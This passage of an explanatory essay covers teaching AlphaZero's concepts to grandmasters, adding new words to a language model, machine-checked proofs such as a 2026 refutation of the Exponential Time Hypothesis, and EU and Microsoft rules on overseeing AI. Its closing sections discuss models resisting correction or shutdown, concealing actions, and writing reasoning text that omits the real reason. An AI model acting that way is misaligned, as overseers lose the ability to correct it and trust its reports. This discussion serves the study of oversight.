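They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which eliminated 27.1% of those remaining. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A concept that passes the novelty test is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in recorded human games, when AlphaZero's own network encodes both. Some player may still have thought of it but never had occasion to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new chess concept may be closely related to old ones, and that people will disagree about how different a concept must be to count as new.

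### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles took part in the teaching experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

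| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. One puzzle illustrates a concept they had to learn. The natural move for White is to bring a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreats to the central square. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and go on developing. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

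Another puzzle for the same concept involves pushing a pawn away from White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. The grandmaster's improvement suggests that a person can start to apply a concept that nobody can define well.

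This is a demanding test of understanding, because the players had to predict the machine's choice in new positions. But the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is limited. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have one of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven. The improvement is probably still not just luck, but it is less certain than reported.

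The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual, which would help with any puzzle chosen for its strangeness. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. They had compared their student networks with students trained on random AlphaZero positions, and the same comparison would have been informative for people. A control group would have been hard to recruit because so few players are this strong, but each player could have studied random positions for some of the puzzles.

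Studies with weaker players can include such controls. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment in teaching simple chess tactics with useful explanations, placebo explanations or none. The placebo matters because, as the photocopier experiment showed, people may respond to an explanation even when it contains no information.

The grandmasters may also have learned more than their scores suggest. In their written comments, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which counted as wrong. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on old habits. The study covered only standard chess, so it is also unclear how far the concepts extend. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a different network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but falls closer to amateur level in Chess960, where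 the pieces start in shuffled positions. If AlphaZero's concepts were as dependent on familiar positions, a player who learned them would have learned something less general than it seemed.

People can also learn from a machine without anyone extracting its concepts. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human Go players have improved since AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. They could study its games as earlier players studied those of masters. Concept vectors might make such study more efficient by grouping positions that call for the same idea, but *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few studies have tried to use the knowledge in superhuman chess programs to teach people.

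### Adding a word to a frozen model

The grandmasters learned the concepts without names for them, but chess players normally use words such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss what they see. Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper that people and AI systems need new words of this kind. A good neologism would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. People could combine it with familiar words, as English speakers combined "house" and "boat". They could also see from the new word that a machine's concept may not be the human one it resembles, which is harder to see from a borrowed name like "sentiment neuron".

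Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add such words to a language model. A model converts each word or word piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. To add a word, the researchers do the following:

1. They add one new embedding, e, and start it off as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word.
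2. They collect questions and add a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word.
3. They pair each question with an answer y⁺ that shows the concept and an ordinary answer y⁻ that does not.
4. They adjust e to make the model more likely to give y⁺, and leave every other number in the model unchanged.

The simplest version of training minimises the average of −log p(y⁺ | x), where x is the question with its request and p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. The researchers got better results from a formula that also rewards the model for preferring y⁺ to y⁻. Because training changes only e, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. The method lets the model read the word but not write it, so the vocabulary is not yet fully shared.

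The model can then describe the word. The researchers ask it for synonyms, or ask it a series of open questions and have a second model summarise the answers. To test a description, they use what they call plug-in evaluation: they replace the new word in the prompt with the description and check whether the model behaves the same way.

They trained words for seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with 700 questions per concept. In the results below, 0% means the model's usual behaviour and 100% means the behaviour in the training examples.

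| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

For example, answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means the answers averaged about two sentences. The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The longer descriptions often worked about as well, even though the model had seen only examples of each concept and never a definition.

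### Synonyms that work only for machines

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers. One suggestion, "lack", seemed wrong, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." Hewitt's blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone.

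Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another example is "unrivaled", which made answers more flattering. Conversely, a person would accept "detailed" as a synonym for a word that produces long answers, but it made Gemma's answers slightly shorter. Someone who judged the model's explanations by whether they sounded right would have rejected "lack" and accepted "detailed".

Some of the odd synonyms may come from the new words' starting embeddings. The embedding of the word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the one for "single", and the model's synonyms for the new word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms had almost no effect in the plug-in test, so the model seems to have been describing the starting embedding rather than what the embedding had learned. The test is useful because it caught this failure.

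Passing the test is weaker evidence that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers included instructions to refuse, misspell words and reply with random strings. It scored 127%, so it made answers worse than the training examples did. It produced the intended kind of behaviour but would give a reader a poor idea of what the training examples looked like. Similarly, activation readers' descriptions could be good enough for reconstruction while getting facts wrong.

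The researchers chose these seven human concepts and taught them to the model. Another new word came closer to a concept that only a machine has. It stood for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, a property people can't reliably judge by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People could therefore intervene by using the word to get such answers, but they still couldn't recognise the answers themselves and hadn't learned the concept.

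### Could a concept be impossible to translate?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) doubted that wholly alien concepts make sense. He argued against the view that people from different cultures or periods might organise experience in ways that cannot be compared. He identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so a completely alien scheme would belong to a language of which we could translate no significant part.

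Davidson argued that to treat sounds as a language, we have to credit the speaker with many specific beliefs and intentions. But we can hardly credit anyone with beliefs that specific unless we can translate their words. So any evidence that we could never translate the sounds would also be evidence that they were not speech. Davidson admitted that the argument was incomplete without a fuller account of how translation and belief depend on each other.

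He also imagined that we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. Plutonian might then seem to express concepts we could not understand. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly. People who ask one AI model to explain another face a similar problem. Plug-in evaluation partly addresses it by letting them check what the translation does, even if they can't read the original.

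Davidson thought that when translation fails only in part, we could use what we share to make sense of the difference. But we would then have no firm way to tell whether the other party has different concepts or just different beliefs. In the chess study, for example, one grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could answer with a rook move that seemed to hold on to an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed. The grandmaster may have lacked AlphaZero's concept, or may have had it and misjudged this rook.

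Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the possibility of alien concepts more seriously. In their 2021 book, *Making AI Intelligible*, they mostly adapted theories of human meaning to AI systems. They make the case for alien contents in a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), where they imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why lifespans in a community are falling. The cause it identifies might not fit "disease", "violence" or any other category of ours. A more extreme case is a system that draws maps and keeps redesigning its own methods until nobody can recognise the results as maps. Even a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may be using our words for a content of its own.

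Cappelen and Dever have two replies to Davidson. First, we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories sort them the same way. Second, Davidson's method of translation relies on a speaker's beliefs and desires, which AI systems may not have. Cappelen and Dever describe their work as exploratory, and they argue only that alien contents are possible.

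The AlphaZero results give their replies some support. Schut and colleagues had evidence of a concept before any person understood it, because another network could learn it and apply it to new positions. Davidson could answer that a chess program doesn't speak, so his argument about languages never applied to it. Much of the disagreement then depends on what counts as a concept. If a concept is any grouping that affects decisions, a machine can clearly have one that no human word matches. The chess results do not settle whether a machine could have a whole language that people could recognise but never begin to translate.

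Freiesleben questions the opposite assumption, that a network must learn human concepts to do human tasks. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by their shapes, but other features might work just as well. Networks can reuse what they have learned on new tasks, which suggests that they acquire some human concepts. Their errors on adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes designed to fool them, suggest that they also rely on non-human ones. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both kinds. Alien concepts may be rarer if many concepts are natural latents, which different learners can translate into their own terms, but some could still exist.

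Freiesleben also counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively. By this definition, a concept can become human over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. AlphaZero's idea about provoking a pawn would become a human concept as soon as a single grandmaster could use it and discuss it with others.

### Impossible to translate, or too expensive to learn

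Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with a concept that has no translation. People can approximate it with a human concept that is close enough, which is how explanations in a user's existing vocabulary work. Or they can learn the concept itself, as the grandmasters tried to. Either approach can fail because it takes too much effort, even if it is possible in principle.

In a program like AlphaZero, the network and a concept's vector together specify that concept completely, and both could be written out in ordinary mathematics. In that sense, none of AlphaZero's concepts is beyond human language. But nobody could apply a concept at the chessboard by working through the calculations of a large network. Hewitt and colleagues similarly accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept, but point out that the description could be too long to use in conversation.

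A new word shortens the conversation, but people still have to learn what it means. Suppose a grandmaster needs 200 puzzles, at half an hour each, to learn one of AlphaZero's concepts thoroughly. A professional might gladly spend those 100 hours, since players cannot consult a computer during a tournament game. An overseer who had to learn 1,000 equally difficult concepts would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. The overseer could learn any one of those concepts, but not all of them. Fifty specialists could divide the work, but each would understand only a small part of the system.

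A failed lesson does not show whether a concept is unlearnable or was inadequately taught. The grandmasters' scores fell on two of AlphaZero's concepts, but the players had seen only about four examples of each and had limited time. They might have learned the concepts from forty examples, or from a different way of teaching, such as trying their own moves against AlphaZero and seeing its replies. No experiment can show that a concept is unlearnable, because it would have to rule out every possible improvement in the teaching. Researchers can measure how much people learn from a given amount of teaching, and an overseer can use that to decide which concepts are worth the time.

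## Machine-checked proofs: relying on a result without understanding how it was found

Mathematicians can rely on a theorem proved by an AI system even if they don't understand the concepts the system used. A computer program can check every step of the proof, regardless of how the system found it or whether anyone can follow it. This makes mathematics the strongest case for letting other evidence substitute for understanding. People still have to understand what the system proved, though, and many mathematicians also want to understand why it is true.

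### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Letovsky (2026) notes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* the deep links between proofs and programs, which the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard first identified. In Lean, a statement acts as a specification, and its proof as a program that meets it.

Suppose the definition of "even" is that a whole number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even could go as follows:

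1. Take two even numbers, a and b. By the definition, a = k + k and b = m + m for some k and m.
2. Offer k + m as the number that makes a + b even.
3. Show that a + b = (k + m) + (k + m), using the rules of addition.

A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. If the second step gave k + 2m, the equation in the third would fail and the kernel would reject the proof. For longer proofs, people and AI systems usually write commands called tactics, such as "simplify both sides", which Lean expands into a full proof for the kernel to check. A bad tactic can make a proof fail, but the kernel will still reject any false step.

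Anyone who relies on the result therefore has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement, but not the author of the proof. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so a reader can check whether the author added the conclusion as an axiom. Programmers have also written independent checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

### A system that learns from the checker

Developers can also use a checker to train a system, because it reliably shows whether each attempt succeeds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, treats proving as a game, much as AlphaZero treats chess. The position is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. In the example above, the first goal is "a + b is even". The tactic "use k + m" replaces it with the equation in step 3, and an arithmetic tactic then removes that goal. Lean returns the new list or an error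 message after each move, and AlphaProof wins when the list is empty. It loses a point for each tactic, so training favours short proofs, whether or not people can follow them.

To train AlphaProof, the researchers used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove or disprove a statement that differed from the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, after days of computing. People wrote the Lean statements for these problems by hand. A mistranslation would have been serious, because AlphaProof might have produced a valid proof of a different problem from the one the organisers set.

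### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a hypothesis about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a set of on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Some methods were faster than trying every setting, but their running time still grew exponentially.

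Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, defines it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity: there is a number c > 0 such that every algorithm that solves 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). To refute it, someone had to find algorithms that beat this limit for every c, however small. OpenAI's model found a single algorithm that does so, with a running time of

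(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where m is the number of rules and O stands for constants that do not depend on n or m. The first factor grows slowly enough to ignore. In the second, log log n / √log n multiplies n in the exponent. If we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant, this multiplier shrinks as follows:

| Number of switches | Multiplier of n in the exponent |
|---|---|
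| 2^16 | 1 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.0625 |

The multiplier approaches zero, so it eventually falls below any c that a defender of ETH might propose, but it falls extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables (switches) and clauses (rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a puzzle on which the algorithm saves time. This doesn't affect the refutation, because ETH is about how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large.

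OpenAI published a Lean proof with the paper. It establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but that bound is enough to refute ETH. Szeider found that the proof's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result for the weaker bound. Anyone who needs the sharper bound has to rely on the paper or on people who have checked it.

Impagliazzo found the first write-up completely unreadable, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to organise outside experts. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, and the group produced a clearer version before the release.

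Two days after the announcement, Fortnow recommended a simpler account by Ryan O'Donnell. Shiva Kintali had posted another, and Anthropic had released its own refutation. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it "safe to assume" that ETH was false. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They said the main ideas were their own, but they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

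Most researchers thus had good reason to accept the result before they understood it. The same was true of another OpenAI proof, on a problem in quantum computing that Henry Yuen had partly solved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version, but he needed time to understand it.

People may never learn how a model found a proof. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI published Lean proofs for ten earlier results, along with a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning that the company kept private. Since a model's text can leave out what determined its output, that account might be wrong. An error in it would mislead a historian or a student looking for a method, but it would not make the theorem less certain.

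### What people still have to understand

A person who relies on a machine-checked proof can skip its steps but has to understand the statement and every definition it uses. If the statement does not express what people meant, a correct proof of it may be worthless.

ETH offers a simple example. Let A stand for an algorithm and φ for a 3-SAT puzzle. Someone who wants to state that a fast algorithm exists might write either of these:

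- **Intended:** ∃A ∀φ, A answers φ correctly within the time limit.
- **Wrong:** ∀φ ∃A, A answers φ correctly within the time limit.

The intended version requires one algorithm that works for every puzzle. The wrong version allows a different algorithm for each puzzle, which makes it trivial to prove. One program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no". Both finish immediately, and for any puzzle one of them is right. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the theorem doesn't show which program is right for a given puzzle.

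A bad definition could do the same damage even with the symbols in the right order. If "algorithm" meant any rule that assigns answers to puzzles, regardless of the steps needed to compute them, then a perfect and instant algorithm would exist by definition. Some of Lean's standard conventions can also make a familiar-looking formula behave differently from the one in a textbook. For whole numbers from zero upwards, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0.

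People therefore need to understand the specification rather than the method. For ETH, someone has to check how the specification defines a puzzle, an algorithm and a unit of time, and that the bound grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c. This takes expertise, but far less work than following a proof that one of the hypothesis's inventors could not read.

Checking that formal statements match the original problems can still create a backlog. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's release of results on 372 problems earlier in October. About 156 of them (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

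An accurate formal statement may also be narrower than its publicity suggests. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in it. But The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the published claim was narrower than the announcement. In the published result, a fluid starting at rest develops a singularity, a point where the equations break down. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem must involve an outside force. Someone who read only a headline about fluids that "blow up" could easily miss that condition.

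Understanding a theorem also means knowing what does not follow from it. Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems are hard. Fortnow explains that those problems may still be hard, but ETH no longer gives a reason to think so. The new algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The Chinese report presents the refutation as an important step towards settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question about hard problems. Fortnow's account gives this less support, because even a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would need a much faster 3-SAT algorithm than the one OpenAI's model found.

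### Mathematicians who want the understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that treats understanding as the purpose of mathematics. In the text, posted by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI systems can solve major problems but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. The medallists fear that if companies produce true-or-false answers faster than people can do this work, the answers could "destroy fertile ground".

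As with the cleaning robot and the vase, the objective "solve the problem" leaves out something people care about. A proof checker cannot help because it checks only whether the proof is correct.

William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, held a similar view in 1994, writing that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). In the same essay, he recalled that after he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, other mathematicians left the field within a few years. He thought many interesting questions remained, and he attributed the departures partly to the way he had written up his results, which were hard to follow without background that few readers had. This is one person's account of one field, but it shows that correct proofs can harm a field in the way the medallists fear.

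People can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript as a student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He really understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the declaration. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that a single person must grasp a whole proof. It is weaker against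 the medallists, because the people who wrote each part of that classification understood it at the time. A new machine proof may have parts that nobody has understood yet.

ETH suggests that people can come to understand such a result quickly, and that AI systems can help them. But it was a favourable case because ETH was famous, its inventors were available, and OpenAI had arranged for experts to study the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" that people must turn into understanding. Hundreds of less famous results are unlikely to get the same attention.

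The two sides want proofs for different purposes. A researcher whose paper assumes ETH needs to know only that the assumption is false, but one who wants to solve a new problem needs the ideas in the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October results could use them for many other things, some of practical value. Aaronson adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI systems. They would still get theorems, but would depend on those systems to decide which questions the ideas could answer. People who want to use a machine's idea without its help have to learn it, as with AlphaZero's chess ideas.

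### Where the specification runs out

Proof checking can replace understanding only if people can write down everything they want and a program can quickly and reliably check whether they got it. Most physical and social tasks fail the first condition. A company cannot define a good manager in Lean, and a hospital that specified only a lower resting heart rate would leave out most of what its patients want.

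Engineers can still verify parts of such systems. Suppose the cleaning robot must stop before it hits anything. If it moves at speed v, reacts after a delay t and slows down at a rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a).

A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs 17.5 cm to stop. An engineer could write a controller that starts to brake when the measured distance falls to 20 cm, and prove in Lean that the robot always stops in time under these conditions. The robot's owner would not need to understand the controller's code.

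However, the proof guarantees safety only when its conditions are met. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the robot needs 30 cm to stop and hits the obstacle. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this floor. The measured distance is a harder problem. A curved glass vase might reflect a sonar pulse away from the sensor, and the robot would then measure the distance to the wall behind it. The proof defines an obstacle as whatever the sensor detects, while the owner would also count the vase.

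A camera with a neural network might detect the vase more often. Engineers can sometimes prove limited facts about such a network, such as that small changes to a particular image will not change its answer. They cannot prove that it recognises every vase, because nobody has a complete definition of a vase in terms of pixels. For this part of the robot, the owner has to rely on tests with real vases or on some understanding of what the network treats as a vase.

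## Rules that require systems people can understand

The owner of a cleaning robot can decide for herself whether tests are enough to trust it. A customer whom an automated system turns down has no such choice, so European Union (EU) law gives her a right to an explanation. Other rules are for the people who supervise AI systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that score people's credit or sort job applications. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code for its own models. All these rules call for understanding, but they differ in who has to understand what:

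| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | A person subject to an automated decision | The reasons: which data the system used, and how |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The reasons: the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The system's output |
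| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Its abilities, limits and output, well enough to intervene |
| Microsoft's draft code | The people overseeing Microsoft's models | The models' reasoning and communication |

Only Microsoft's code comes close to requiring that a system use concepts people can understand. A system can often meet the EU rules even if it uses categories that people have no name for.

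### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not provided it.

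The company had only supplied the score, and the operator had refused the contract. But in 2023 the EU court ruled in another case, SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that this ruling did not settle how much the customer may learn.

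The City of Vienna then had to enforce the Austrian court's order. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, the company gave only limited explanations and invoked its trade secrets. In February 2022 a Vienna court asked the EU court what the customer was entitled to, and the EU court answered three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

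The EU court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the customer's data, concisely and in a form she can understand. She must be able to tell which of her data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding how the decision was made.

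The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a scoring system starts everyone at 500 points, adds 2 for each month at their current address, up to 60 months, and subtracts 15 for each credit application in the past year. The operator requires 560 points. A customer with 14 months at her address and two applications scores 500 + 28 − 30 = 498. The company could tell her that she would have passed with 45 months at her address, since 500 + 90 − 30 = 560, but not with 14 months and no applications, which would have given her only 528. If she has actually lived there for 50 months, she can tell that the company has the wrong figure for her address and report the mistake.

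The company could give the same kind of explanation if the scorer were a neural network with groupings nobody had named. It would rerun the network with 45 months instead of 14 and report what changed. People can therefore understand an explanation even if they can't understand the system's concepts.

But suppose the record is correct and the customer is a nurse who moves every year for her training. To argue that her moves reveal nothing about whether she pays her bills, she needs to know why the scorer counts a short stay against her, and a network's scoring may not follow any reason she would recognise. The duty to explain the "principles" seems to entitle her to such a reason, but companies may be able to comply more easily by following the court's suggestion about alternative results.

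Companies can also be selective about which changes they mention. If a scorer uses 20 pieces of data, a company could vary each one alone or any of 190 pairs together, and it might mention only the changes least likely to cause a complaint. The words "actually applied" rule out an invented explanation more clearly than a selective one.

Checking for either problem requires access to the scorer. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret, and datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes how Dun & Bradstreet used this rule to withhold its calculation logic and exact data sources. The EU court rejected this general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU,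 judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, people receive an explanation of the procedure and principles instead of the algorithm itself, with closed proceedings where secrets prevent this. The judge or an expert may then have to understand much more of the system than the customer does.

### When an employee makes the final decision

The GDPR's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, though the Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in SCHUFA. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions an employee makes with the help of a high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects someone. The organisation that made the decision must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already grant this right.

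If courts read Article 86 narrowly, a bank could comply by telling an applicant that she scored 498, that it normally requires 560, and that its employee saw no reason for an exception. This would describe the system's role but give her almost nothing to dispute. Article 86 will help her much more if courts count the facts behind the score among the "main elements" of the decision.

### Understanding enough to oversee

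Articles 13 and 14 concern supervision. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system's instructions must cover matters such as its purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a system without such features can apparently still comply.

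Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, or stop the system. The article warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation.

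Suppose a hospital system gives a patient a risk score of 0.8. Doctors need to know what the score means, for example that about 80 of every 100 patients with that score become seriously ill. They also need to know for which patients the score is unreliable. They can learn both from test results, without knowing how the system groups patients. Neither article requires that people be able to understand the system's concepts, or even the reason for each output.

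This standard may be too low to make the power to override very useful. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. An overseer who reverses ten at random will on average spoil nine correct decisions and fix one mistake, leaving 82 right. Overriding helps only if the overseer has some way to tell which decisions are wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect of them. An explanation would not necessarily solve this, but an overseer who learns from it that the system used the wrong address has a good reason to step in.

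These duties do not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Microsoft's rule for its own models

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* sets out a broader view of what people need to understand. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft planned to revise the draft after a six-week consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

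Microsoft's code requires models to make their reasoning visible at all times and forbids them to conceal actions or obscure communication, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). Models must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and any agents they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. Baronchelli quotes the code's reason for such rules: "[I]f humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it."

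Taken literally, this line is too strong. People can stop a robot without understanding it, and they can check a machine's proof without following it. The line is more convincing for agents that write messages and make plans, because overseers often want to know what will happen next while they can still prevent it. No current frontier model meets the line if it covers everything inside a model. If it covers only the text a model writes, developers can try to comply, but readable text can still omit the real reason or use familiar words in unfamiliar ways.

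A code of conduct that forbids a model to hide anything also can't ensure that its reasoning text is accurate, because badly chosen rewards can cause the model to leave things out without intending to conceal them. The developer has to choose training methods that prevent these omissions and check the result. A rule requiring developers to measure how well the text predicts behaviour, and to publish the results, would be easier to enforce than a ban on hiding reasoning.

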